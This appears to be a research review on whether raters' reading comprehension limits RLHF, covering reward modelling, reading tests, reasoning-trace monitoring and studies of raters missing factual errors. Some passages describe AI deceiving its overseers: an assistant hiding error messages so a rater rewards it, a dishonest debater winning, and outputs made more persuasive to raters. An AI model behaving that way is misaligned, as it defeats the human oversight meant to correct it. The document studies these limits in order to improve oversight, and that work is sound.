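# Does the reading comprehension of human raters limit feedback-based alignment?

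## How human ratings train a model, and where reading comes in

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers use it mainly on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The people who judge the outputs are called raters. Some are crowdworkers, whom firms hire online for small tasks, and some are expert raters, who have training in the subject.

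Most of what these raters judge is text, so the method depends on how well they read. A rater who misreads can mark the worse of two answers as better, and the developer then trains the model on that mark. How much this matters depends on how often raters misread, whether their mistakes are systematic, and whether those mistakes affect the finished model.

### From a rating to a trained model

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the language model against that reward model. An early OpenAI project, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), shows what each stage involves. Its aim was a model that writes good short summaries of Reddit posts.

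They began with a language model already trained on human-written summaries, and sampled several summaries of each post from it and from other sources. A rater then saw the post with two of the summaries and marked, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one was better. This produced a preference pair, which is two outputs for the same prompt with a label marking the one the rater preferred. The team released about 65,000 of these comparisons.

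The team next built a reward model to predict the score a rater would give. They took a copy of the language model, replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjusted it until the summaries that raters had preferred tended to get the higher number. In the last stage, the language model wrote summaries, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the language model towards summaries that scored well. The team subtracted a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, partly because a reward model's scores mean little on text unlike its training data. This stage ran for a million summaries. No person read more than a small fraction of them, so the reward model could repeat the raters' mistakes from the comparisons without anyone noticing.

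Raters preferred the summaries of a small model trained this way to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times its size that had only imitated human examples, the figure was 43 percent.

Developers ask raters to compare answers because judging is easier than writing. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert cautions that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. Some rating scales have a midpoint for ties, but one that Anthropic used in its early work had eight points and no midpoint, so a rater who could not tell the answers apart still had to favor one. Developers now also use AI feedback, meaning ratings from a model instead of a person, and Lambert notes that the mix of human and AI ratings used to train the latest models is not public.

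### The Bradley-Terry formula

To turn choices into scores, developers need a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of outputs A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred. With a lead of one point, the higher-scoring output has a 73 percent chance, and with a lead of three points it has a 95 percent chance. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare these scores to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. The reward model is fitted by finding the scores that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

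In this formula, each output has one underlying worth, which the rater perceives with some error. The error matters only when two outputs are close in worth, so raters almost never misjudge large differences. Christiano and colleagues modified this by assuming that a rater answers at random 10 percent of the time, since people make mistakes at a roughly constant rate however obvious the answer is. With that correction, the chance of choosing the better output never rises above 95 percent.

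Real raters depart from the formula in other ways. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points to cycles, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and to raters who want different things. Misreading is another departure. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) lists poor perception of the differences between two items as a source of noise, which is how it is conventionally classified. But if most raters overlook a serious mistake in one of two summaries, their choices will show a small or reversed gap in quality when the real gap is large. The fitted scores will then reflect those choices instead of the real gap.

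### One rater, one task

Suppose a rater compares two summaries of a 4,000-word report on a drug trial. The trial found that the drug relieved pain. The report also gives a hazard ratio of 0.91 for returns to hospital, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.78 to 1.06, which means the trial did not establish any effect on returns. Summary A gets both findings right. The rater picks Summary B, which reads more smoothly but states that the drug reduced returns to hospital.

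The rater may have read the whole report carefully but not understood the statistics, in which case more time with it would probably not have helped. A hazard ratio of 0.91 looks like a 9 percent reduction to anyone who does not know that a confidence interval containing 1 means there may be no reduction. This is a comprehension failure, a wrong judgment made because the rater did not understand what the text says or implies.

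The rater may also have had no time to read the report. At 250 words a minute, the report alone takes sixteen minutes, and a rater whose pay assumes five will look at the opening and check that both summaries sound like it. Casper and colleagues point out that firms often pay per item, which rewards cutting corners. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 crowdworkers compare pairs of chatbot responses on a screen that blurred all the text except where they moved the mouse. Although the items averaged only 356 words, including the prompt, the crowdworkers tended to skip the later parts of responses. Some of that skipping is harmless, since one clearly bad answer can settle a comparison early, but raters are more likely to miss a mistake near the end of a text.

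The remaining possibility is that the rater saw only the two summaries and not the text needed to judge them. This is an access limit, and even a statistician with plenty of time could not have known that B was wrong. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, observe that earlier mathematical analyses of RLHF assumed a rater who sees everything. In their example, an assistant installs software and can hide its error messages. A rater who takes a clean log as a good sign will reward the assistant for hiding errors.

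In all three cases the dataset records that B beat A, but the remedies have little in common. The misread statistics call for a better-trained rater, the skimming for more paid time, and the missing report for a change to the screen. Casper and colleagues regard mistakes from haste and missing information as tractable, meaning that better practice within RLHF could deal with them. They regard the difficulty people have in judging hard tasks, even with full information and plenty of time, as fundamental. These causes overlap in practice (a difficult text also takes longer to read), and many studies cannot show which one was at work.

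The rater may also have understood the report, noticed the mistake in B, and preferred B anyway because it explains the main finding in words a patient could follow. That is a considered preference, with no error on the rater's part, and the instructions may even encourage it. Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters a list of qualities in rough order of weight, with clarity above accuracy. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces much of the disagreement between raters to sensible causes of this kind, such as taste, formatting, and views on when a model should refuse a request.

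It is hard to tell considered preferences from mistakes using ratings alone. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, propose checking whether a rater gives the same answer when a question is repeated or reworded. They argue that many answers on value-laden questions reflect no settled view. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. Checking consistency will not expose a misreading, though, because someone who misreads 0.91 as a reduction will misread it the same way next time.

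### Gold labels

Researchers can expose it with a gold label, which is the answer they treat as correct when they score a rater's judgment. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024), a talk by a researcher who had worked on these problems at OpenAI, describes several ways to get one. Researchers can check an outcome, for example by running a piece of code to see whether it works. They can pay someone more expert for a better judgment. Or they can plant a flaw in an output, so that they know the altered version is very probably worse. In the drug example, a researcher could write summary A, change the one finding to make B, and count how often raters choose A, which would be 50 percent of the time if they were guessing.

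When raters judge outputs one at a time, overall accuracy can mislead. If 90 of 100 summaries are correct, a rater who approves all of them is right 90 percent of the time but catches none of the 10 incorrect ones. That rater's false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs accepted as correct, is 100 percent.

Gold labels have their own weaknesses. Leike warns that planted flaws are hard to make natural, so success at finding them may not carry over to the mistakes models actually make. Developers also most need human judgment on questions that don't have checkable answers.

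When no gold label exists, researchers measure agreement instead. Stiennon and colleagues found that raters agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time on one set of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time. Agreement between researchers rose to about 95 percent on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion evidently could resolve some of the disagreement, but we can't tell from the figure whether it corrected misreadings or only aligned tastes. High agreement also doesn't establish that anyone is right, since two people can misread a sentence in the same way.

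### How the worry arose

The first large demonstrations of the method involved no reading. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing agents by asking people to compare video clips one or two seconds long, and each answer took three to five seconds on average. The raters could still be fooled. OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), said the algorithm's performance was "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition". It described a robot that appeared to grasp an object but had only learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera. The evaluators could not see depth, so the researchers added visual cues to the scene, which solved that particular problem.

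Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, turned the worry into a research programme. They argued that people give wrong answers because of bias, missing expertise and limited capacity to reason, and that only experiments on people could show how badly this affects alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want. They focused mainly on debate, in which two people or models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. A single anecdote from an informal trial shows a clear failure of comprehension. Two debaters argued over a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who misunderstood the question and sided with the dishonest debater. The honest debater did not know about the misunderstanding and so never corrected it.

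Later that year Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. Their model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so 98 percent of the time on news and 71 percent on Reddit. Raters still preferred its summaries to human-written ones by wide margins. The researchers did not think accuracy explained this preference, although copied sentences are usually true and they found 29 of 30 news summaries accurate. They noted that checking for copying is quick, and raters who mainly checked for that could work fast.

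Stiennon and colleagues tried to fix this the next year. They gave raters detailed instructions, paid them by the hour, answered questions in a shared chat room, and dismissed those who performed worst. They also had raters write down what each summary seemed to say before seeing the post, which revealed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would miss. The high agreement they reported is good evidence that careful management improves ratings, but it comes from short posts in forums the team had selected as understandable to the general population. It doesn't show that raters would do as well with technical reports. The team said they most wanted to work next on tasks that people cannot easily evaluate. Work on that problem is now called scalable oversight, and it develops methods meant to let people supervise outputs they could not reliably check unaided.

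### What "limit" could mean

The claim that raters' comprehension limits RLHF could mean at least three things. The mildest is that poor comprehension makes ratings noisier. Random errors are equally likely in either direction and average out over many ratings, so this limit mostly adds the cost of collecting more ratings. Stiennon and colleagues found that using the majority view of three raters instead of one rater's view raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent.

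Biased ratings would be a more serious problem. If raters who miss the false claim in summary B also tend to like its smoother prose, their mistakes favour one kind of output, and averaging doesn't remove the error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same argument about raters in distress. It concludes that a bias they share can pass into the reward model and then into the trained model's behaviour, though its numbers are illustrative rather than measured.

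Raters preferred the summarisation model's summaries to the human ones, so the raters' own writing ability does not limit the model's. The strongest form of the claim, that a trained model can get no better than its raters, could therefore hold only for their ability to recognise better output. In 2024, Leike thought people could still usually tell whether a chatbot's answer was good, but he expected that to stop being true as models improved.

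Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. A test on which raters answer 60 percent of questions correctly shows that they make many mistakes, but not which kind of answer those mistakes favor. If training makes a model's wrong answers more convincing to raters, that suggests bias, but the model may still be improving on questions its raters cannot answer. To find a ceiling, researchers would have to compare the trained model's accuracy with its raters' accuracy.

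## Reading tests: how much raters understand of long and technical text

Most measurements of how well people understand long texts come from tests built for language models. The builders also pay people to take the tests so they can compare the models' scores with human scores. These people answer questions about a text instead of comparing two outputs, so their scores are indirect evidence about raters. But many of them are crowdworkers, and the tests have gold labels, so the scores can show how often such people make mistakes and how much that depends on time.

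### QuALITY, with and without a time limit

The most informative of these tests is *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), for which a team at New York University (NYU) collected 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 passages of English prose. The passages average 5,159 tokens (the fragments of words that language models process), or a little under 4,000 words. Three quarters of the questions are about stories, mostly science fiction, and most of the others are about articles from the magazine *Slate*. The team advised the question writers to skip any passage they found very technical.

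Many earlier tests used short texts, or questions that a reader could answer from one excerpt. Pang and colleagues hired 22 writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, to read passages in full and write ten questions on each. One question was "Why does Howell not want Linton to approach Snead in the restaurant?" The writers earned a bonus for each question that careful readers got right and hurried readers got wrong.

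Forty-five crowdworkers then took the test in two forms. In the timed form, they could study the question and its four options for as long as they liked before the passage appeared. They had 40 seconds to skim the passage or search it for keywords, and 5 more to choose an answer after it disappeared. They answered 48.2 percent of the questions correctly, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. Five people tried each question, and most of them answered incorrectly on 49.9 percent of the questions, which the team labelled the hard half.

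In the untimed form, the crowdworkers read the whole passage and answered all 20 questions on it, which took 50 to 60 minutes, including some extra questions about the quality of each item. Their individual answers matched the gold label 91.2 percent of the time. For the headline figure on human accuracy, the team gave 20 passages to crowdworkers who had not worked on them before and took the majority answer of three people. That answer was correct on 93.5 percent of questions, with 97.0 percent on the easy half and 89.1 percent on the hard half.

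The same pool of crowdworkers scored about 48 percent under time pressure and about 91 percent when they had time to read. This is strong evidence that haste caused most of their mistakes in the timed form. The gap is even larger on the hard half, but partly because of how that half was defined. A question was classed as hard because hurried readers had failed it, and some questions probably qualified only because the five people who tried them were unlucky.

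The untimed scores also somewhat overstate how well individuals understood the text, because a majority vote of three can cancel out one person's mistake. If three people each had an 85 percent chance of being right, independently of one another, at least two of them would be right on about 94 percent of questions. In practice people tend to miss the same questions, so the typical individual's accuracy was probably above 85 percent, as the 91.2 percent figure suggests. But that figure is also inflated, because the team set the gold labels by a majority vote that included the same crowdworkers' answers. They also dropped the 12 percent of questions on which no majority formed or which most crowdworkers considered ambiguous or unanswerable.

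The readers were also not typical. The team invited only people with more than 1,000 approved tasks. Of these, 148 took a qualifying test on a passage of about 3,000 words, and 45 passed. To pass, a candidate could miss at most one of the clear questions and had to notice at least one of two deliberately ambiguous ones, so some of those who failed may have understood the passage well enough. During the project, the team dropped 11 people whose accuracy fell below 75 percent in any round and had others redo their work. The 103 candidates who failed the test never got an hour with each passage, so the untimed score is a poor guide to what an unscreened crowdworker would understand.

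Even the timed score may overstate how much people understood. A language model that saw the questions and options but not the passage scored 43.3 percent after training on this test and a similar one. People can also spot a plausible option without reading the passage, so part of their 48.2 percent may not reflect reading. Their scores also rose during the project, from 39.5 percent in the first round to 58.4 percent in the last. Pang and colleagues think people had probably found better ways to search for answers.

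Searching would help a rater less than it helps someone taking the QuALITY test, who knows from each question what to look for. Crowdworkers judged that only about a quarter of the hard questions needed a third or more of the passage to answer. A person checking a summary isn't told which of its claims is wrong, so they have to look up every claim or read the whole source. The timed test is easier than rating in this respect, although its time limit is stricter than most rating work would impose.

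### How much of a passage a person can read

Later experiments on training and debate reuse QuALITY's passages, so it helps to know how quickly people can read them. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average, with most people between 175 and 300. At those speeds, a 4,000-word passage takes about 17 minutes on average, and between 13 and 23 minutes for most people.

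| Time available | Words read at 238 a minute | Share of the passage | Share at 175 to 300 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 159 | 4% | 3–5% |
| 90 seconds | 357 | 9% | 7–11% |
| 3 minutes | 714 | 18% | 13–23% |
| 17 minutes | all 4,000 | 100% | 74–100% |

People read fiction a little faster, at 260 words a minute, so an average reader would finish a story of this length in about 15 minutes.

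Raters may well read more slowly than Brysbaert's participants, who were mostly university students reading for comprehension or for fun. In one study, students averaged 248 words a minute and a sample from the wider community averaged 218. People who read English as a second language are also slower. Brysbaert excluded studies of proofreading and of studying a text to retrieve facts, which are closer to what a rater does.

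He does describe one old test that resembles checking for errors. Students read college-level paragraphs of about 52 words and marked a word near the end of each that did not fit. They read about 154 words a minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978. At 130 words a minute, 4,000 words take 31 minutes. A false claim in a summary is probably harder to catch than a misfit word, since the evidence against it may be several pages away in another document.

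This reading takes the same time however many labels the rater then gives. QuALITY's untimed readers used one reading for 20 questions, but a rater who compares two summaries of one report and then moves on to a different report gives only one label per reading. QuALITY's readers earned about $16 an hour, and at that rate 17 minutes of reading costs about $4.50 before the rater has looked at either summary.

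When documents are much longer, even experts read only part of them. *LongBench v2* (2024), another test for language models, asked experts about single documents roughly ten times as long as QuALITY's. The experts spent a median of 8.9 minutes on a question, enough to read about 2,100 words, and got 55 percent right. On questions that drew on several documents, they spent 6.1 minutes and got 36 percent right. They could answer "I don't know" after 15 minutes, so some of the shortfall may come from people giving up. Length alone doesn't explain these scores, since the experts got 79 percent right on long records of dialogue in about the same time.

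### Technical questions and missing knowledge

More time should help less when the reader lacks the background. The best-known evidence comes from GPQA, a test that David Rein and colleagues released in 2023. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote four-option questions that they hoped nobody could answer by searching the web. Other specialists in each question's field and skilled people from outside it then tried to answer them.

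*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the outsiders answered only 34 percent correctly, even with unrestricted web access. One of GPQA's makers wrote in a post on an NYU site that they spent more than 35 minutes on each question on average and that there were large bonuses for correct answers. An average adult can read more than 8,000 words in 35 minutes. If the outsiders either knew an answer or guessed blindly, a score of 34 percent means they knew about 12 percent of the answers. By the same calculation, the specialists, who scored 65 percent, knew a little over half.

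Flawed questions account for some of the specialists' shortfall. After people on Twitter pointed out a mistake in a physics question, the NYU post conceded that up to about a third of the questions might contain mistakes, since specialists disagreed with the question writer that often. In a quarter of those disagreements, the specialist had described making a slip. Counting those cases as agreement raises the agreement rate to 74 percent and leaves up to 26 percent of the questions in doubt. A flawed question can still have a recognisable answer. The physics question misused a technical term and had an error in a formula, but a physicist told the team that the intended option was clear.

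These flaws do not explain why the outsiders did so badly, because faulty questions handicap everyone and the specialists still scored 31 points higher. The obvious explanation is that the outsiders lacked the necessary knowledge, since they had motivation, time and access to the web. However, their 34 percent score does not show how often outsiders understand technical text in general, because the writers deliberately aimed for questions that outsiders would get wrong.

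People who check the test itself face the same problem. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a statistical search for wrong gold labels across several tests. The search flagged 6 of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset that specialists tended to get right and most outsiders got wrong. The researchers still treated all 165 labels as correct, reasoning that non-experts could not reliably judge them.

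Models now do very well on that subset. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3 percent, according to the *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. The page also shows the specialists' 65 percent, but that figure comes from the full set of questions before filtering, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, an outsider who rates such a model's answers in these fields will usually be judging work they could not have produced. They may be able to judge it anyway, because they see a worked answer, while GPQA's outsiders had to reach one on their own. A clear explanation in that answer could help the rater, though a persuasive wrong one could mislead them.

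### Reading a model's reasoning

Many recent models write out a long reasoning trace before they answer, and developers hope that people or other models can check it for signs of trouble. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested how well people do this. They gave seven computer science graduate students who worked with language models 60 traces, each written in response to a harmful request, such as how to smuggle drugs across a border. The students predicted whether the model would go on to give a safe answer, usually a refusal, or a harmful one. About half of the students also received 100 traces with known outcomes to learn from.

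The students without these examples were right 78 percent of the time, and those with them 76 percent. A student who always predicted harm might have scored nearly as well, because in some of the study's data up to 75 percent of the traces led to a harmful answer. A better measure is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and here combines the share of safe answers that the students foresaw with the share of their "safe" predictions that were correct. Students without the examples scored 0.57, and those with them 0.52. Agreement was 0.50 among students without the examples and 0.29 among those with them, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. These differences mean little with three or four people in each group, but there is no sign that studying examples helped.

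Students also found the reading burdensome. One estimated that studying the 100 examples properly would take at least 12 hours, and another estimated 20, or about 7 to 12 minutes per trace. Some relied instead on cues such as the length of a trace or the word "illegal", but found that these did not reliably predict the outcome.

Poor comprehension is unlikely to be the main reason for these results. The traces were in coherent English, and none of the students reported trouble reading them. The task was hard because a model could describe a request as illegal and then carry it out anyway. Chan and colleagues also trained a simple statistical classifier on the model's internal activity, using the same 100 examples, and it predicted the outcomes better than the students or OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did. The text apparently left out some of what a reader needed to know, so the failure is closer to an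 access limit than to a misreading.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, found something similar with simpler material. Their 80 participants, all native English speakers with degrees, read traces in which models solved grade-school maths problems. Participants had to pick which of four earlier sentences had influenced a given sentence, meaning that the given sentence changed when the researchers deleted the earlier one and let the model continue. In one example, the model writes that each sprint is 60 metres long. Deleting the earlier sentence that gave the distance did not change this statement, but deleting a passing remark about breaking the problem down step by step did. Participants were right 29 percent of the time, against 25 percent for guessing. Neither a higher degree nor more time on a question made a detectable difference.

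This study, too, tests knowledge of how models behave more than understanding of what a text means. But it also directly checks whether readers' mistakes cancel out. On half the questions, at least half the participants chose the same answer, and that shared answer was right only 40 percent of the time. The wrong shared answers were systematic errors, and a majority vote would have preserved most of them.

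Raw traces are also unpleasant to read. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, showed separate groups of 25 people either traces from DeepSeek R1 or short summaries of them. Participants rated the traces 3.46 out of 5 for being easy to follow without confusion and the summaries 4.54, and they found the traces much more mentally demanding. But the researchers did not test comprehension, and a summary can feel clearer because it leaves out the step a checker needs.

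### Separating time from knowledge

On QuALITY's mostly non-technical prose, the timed crowdworkers scored about 52 points below a perfect score, and people with time to read scored about 43 points higher than they did. The remaining 9 points reflect some mixture of misreading, carelessness and doubtful gold labels. On GPQA, people who spent more than half an hour per question still scored 31 points below the specialists, and another half hour probably wouldn't have closed that gap. Because the two datasets tested different people on different tasks, these figures can't be combined to estimate how much of a typical rater's error comes from lack of time and how much from lack of expertise.

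Knowledge also saves time, since a statistician can go straight to the confidence interval in a drug-trial report while a layperson first has to learn what one is. None of these studies gave the same technical document to specialists and outsiders under several different time limits. Such an experiment could show whether a crowdworker who doesn't understand the interval after five minutes still doesn't understand it after thirty.

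## Ratings checked against known errors

Reading tests give only indirect evidence of how well raters judge a model's outputs. To measure how often raters judge wrongly, researchers show them outputs with known errors. Some researchers find these errors by checking real outputs more carefully than the raters do, and others insert errors themselves.

### Attentive raters who miss factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, hired crowdworkers who were native English speakers with perfect approval records. The workers read news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions written by several language models. One group marked each text for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusals of reasonable requests. A separate group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5.

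As an attention check, the team sometimes paired an output with the same model's answer to a different prompt. Crowdworkers scored the misplaced answer lower more than 97 percent of the time, so nearly all of them were looking at what they rated. But a misplaced answer, such as a recipe for sloe gin in place of a news summary, is obvious at a glance. The check doesn't test whether raters can spot a false claim in an answer on the right topic, which requires knowing the subject or looking the claim up.

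To find out which errors affected the overall score, the researchers fitted a Lasso regression. It predicts each output's score as

score = b − (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₁₀e₁₀)

Here b is the predicted score of an output with no marked errors. Each e is 1 if crowdworkers marked a given kind of error and 0 otherwise, and each w is the number of points subtracted for that error. An ordinary regression sets the weights to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. A Lasso regression adds a penalty for the total size of the weights, which reduces the least useful ones to zero.

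Six of the ten kinds of error received a weight, and the other four occurred in fewer than 1 percent of outputs. Refusals lowered an output's score the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the prompt lowered it much less. The scorers may have noticed factual errors but minded them less than refusals, so these weights don't prove that they overlooked the errors. The error marks also came from other crowdworkers, who could have missed some errors.

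A further experiment tested how many errors crowdworkers missed. For some outputs, the researchers gave the models a hidden instruction to sound cautious, assertive, simple or complex. The assertive instruction was to respond "as if you are very knowledgeable about the topic". Crowdworkers marked errors in 1,500 outputs, with and without these instructions, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of them to estimate the true error rates.

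The table shows the share of outputs, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error. The last column divides the crowdworkers' figure by the researchers'. This ratio is the largest share of the errors that the crowdworkers could have caught, which they would have reached only if every error they marked was real.

| Tone instruction | Crowdworkers found | Researchers found | Largest share caught |
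|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

If the 300 outputs were typical, the crowdworkers missed at least 79 percent of the outputs with a factual error when there was no tone instruction, and at least 91 percent when the tone was assertive. The figures for each tone are rough because the 300 outputs were spread over five versions, with only about 60 in each. The difference between 20.3 and 24.6 percent of 60 is two or three outputs.

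The difference between cautious and assertive outputs is larger. Crowdworkers marked errors about three times as often in the cautious outputs as in the assertive ones, but the researchers found errors half as often in the cautious outputs. These tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Raters who trust a confident tone make a systematic error, and other researchers have since looked for this bias in large preference datasets.

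The crowdworkers probably missed most of the errors because they worked too fast. The instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so they had access to sources. But the team paid 60 pence for each pair of outputs, and the median crowdworker earned more than £13 an hour, so they spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time they had to read the prompt and both outputs and answer 14 questions about errors.

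The "experts" in this comparison were Hosking and colleagues themselves. They are language researchers with no obvious expertise in the products and household tasks the outputs described, so they probably found more errors because they looked harder. They also knew what they expected to find, and they concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

The crowdworkers' general impression of an output also affected how they judged its facts. They marked answers that didn't fit the request as factually wrong more often than answers that did, although they were told to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters can therefore mark an error without having found one.

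### Errors planted in factual answers

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, added factual errors to answers so that they would know where the errors were. They took 100 prompts from the LongFact collection and had a small OpenAI model answer each one twice, in five or eight sentences. They then changed one to three facts, such as a name, a number or a date, in one of the two answers. They corrected any obvious errors they noticed in the other.

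Three people compared the answers in each pair. On average they called 18 percent of pairs ties, and when they chose, they picked the more accurate answer 76.83 percent of the time. That makes about 63 right choices, 19 wrong ones and 18 ties in every 100 judgments. If we assume people who chose had either spotted an error or guessed at random, about 54 percent of their choices came from spotting an error, or 44 percent of all judgments.

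In one pair of answers about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, the altered answer gives the tower nine storeys and the other gives it eight. A careful reader would notice the conflict but could not tell from the text which number was right. A mistake on a pair like this shows that the rater lacked a fact, but reveals little about how well they read.

Findeis (2026), in *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, explains that the rating process was proprietary and that he cannot publish its full details. We don't know how long the raters had or whether they could search the web for the fact, so we can't say whether their mistakes came from haste, missing knowledge or lack of web access. Some of these ratings may not have been mistakes, because the two answers also differed in wording and a rater could have preferred the altered one for its style.

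The team ran the same test on AI raters, including GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. When they asked GPT-4o only to select the better answer, it picked the more accurate one 63 percent of the time. That rose to 81 percent when they gave it a fact-checking tool, which split each answer into separate claims, searched the web for each one and reported which claims the results supported.

GPT-4o improved almost as much without any web search. A longer prompt, which among other things told it to write its own answer first, raised its accuracy to 78 percent, and adding the fact-checking tool raised it to 80 percent. The model seems to have already stored many of the relevant facts but failed to use them when asked for a quick choice. Turning on web search through OpenAI's standard interface, without the step that separated the claims, did not noticeably improve accuracy.

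The human score of 76.83 percent is close to the best AI results, but it excludes ties, and the AI raters had to choose every time. If each tie counts as half a right answer, the human raters scored about 72 percent, which is above GPT-4o with the simple prompt and below GPT-4o with either the longer prompt or the fact-checking tool.

### Summaries with the source on the screen

Raters in both studies needed facts from outside the text. A person who checks a summary against its source has all the evidence at hand, so missing knowledge should matter less.

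People still miss errors under these conditions. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) rechecked summaries from DeFacto, an older dataset that labels each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its source. A language model flagged possible errors, and the researchers judged each one. Of 500 summaries labelled consistent, 128 contained an inconsistency. The researchers kept 284 as consistent and dropped the remaining 88, mostly because they could not decide. Across the whole sample, the number of known errors rose by 31 percent, from 1,627 to 2,131.

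These summaries required little specialist knowledge, so the people who first labelled them may have missed errors through haste or misreading. They may also have used a looser definition of an error than the researchers, who counted any detail the source did not support, even if it was true. For example, one summary called a darts player Australian, but the article did not give his nationality. The original labeller had not objected to this, and many raters would reasonably let it pass.

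Whatever the cause, about a quarter of the "consistent" labels would be wrong under the stricter standard. If a careful rater objected to one of those 128 summaries, a researcher using the old labels would wrongly score the objection as a mistake.

To check their own reliability, the researchers had two people judge each of 150 examples, and these pairs of judgments agreed 88 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects a figure like this for luck:

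κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Their kappa was 0.73, which implies a p_e of about 0.56. Careful people can therefore mostly agree on whether a suggested error is real, at least after excluding cases nobody can settle. However, both people judged the same suggestions from the model, which is easier than finding errors unprompted.

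Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, asked crowdworkers to find errors without such help, and they agreed far less. The 124 crowdworkers checked hotel "highlights", which are short model-written lines that advertise a feature of a hotel. They compared each highlight with the hotel's description and marked any words that were incorrect, misleading or impossible to check. Two people checked each of the 496 highlights.

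The researchers measured agreement with an F1 score, which would be 1 if two people's marks always matched. When any overlap between marks counted as a match, the score was 0.28 for hotels with shorter descriptions and 0.34 for those with longer ones. When the two people also had to name the same kind of error, the scores fell to 0.11 and 0.20.

Many of the crowdworkers' error marks were wrong as well as inconsistent. Experts at the hotel-search company trivago reviewed 60 of them and found no error in 32. False alarms were more common with longer descriptions. The researchers suspect that crowdworkers who could not quickly find a fact in the description marked it as unsupported, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the browser's search function.

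Only 24 percent of the crowdworkers passed the attention checks, one of which described a hotel in Dubai as having a view across the Hudson River. Catching that error takes little reading skill, so low effort probably explains more of these results than poor comprehension does. The crowdworkers earned £8 an hour, plus a bonus of £4.60 an hour for passing the checks, so they had a reason to take care.

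Hosking's crowdworkers marked too few errors and Schmidtová's marked too many, although both groups seem to have cut their checking short. The difference may come from the tasks. A rater who skips the web search needed to check a claim will usually let the claim stand, while a rater who has to find support for a claim in a description, and doesn't find it, will mark the claim as an error. Haste may therefore push ratings towards approval in one task and towards rejection in another, so a single adjustment is unlikely to correct for it easily.

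### What experts and trained readers add

Experts should catch errors that raters without subject knowledge miss. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu, Song and colleagues hired 13 people with at least a bachelor's degree in one of seven fields, such as biology, law or history. These experts compared pairs of answers to questions from Reddit and reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question. One of them faulted an answer for suggesting that blood thinners break up clots, which they cannot do. A rater without medical knowledge could understand that answer and still accept it.

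The researchers compared 50 of the experts' written reasons with 50 from crowdworkers on WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project. The experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of their reasons and the crowdworkers in 20. WebGPT's crowdworkers mostly judged accuracy by looking for each statement in a set of supporting documents, which covered only part of an answer. The experts based their decision on completeness in 12 cases and the crowdworkers in 6. A reader who doesn't know the subject can't tell when an answer leaves out something important, even if every sentence in it is true.

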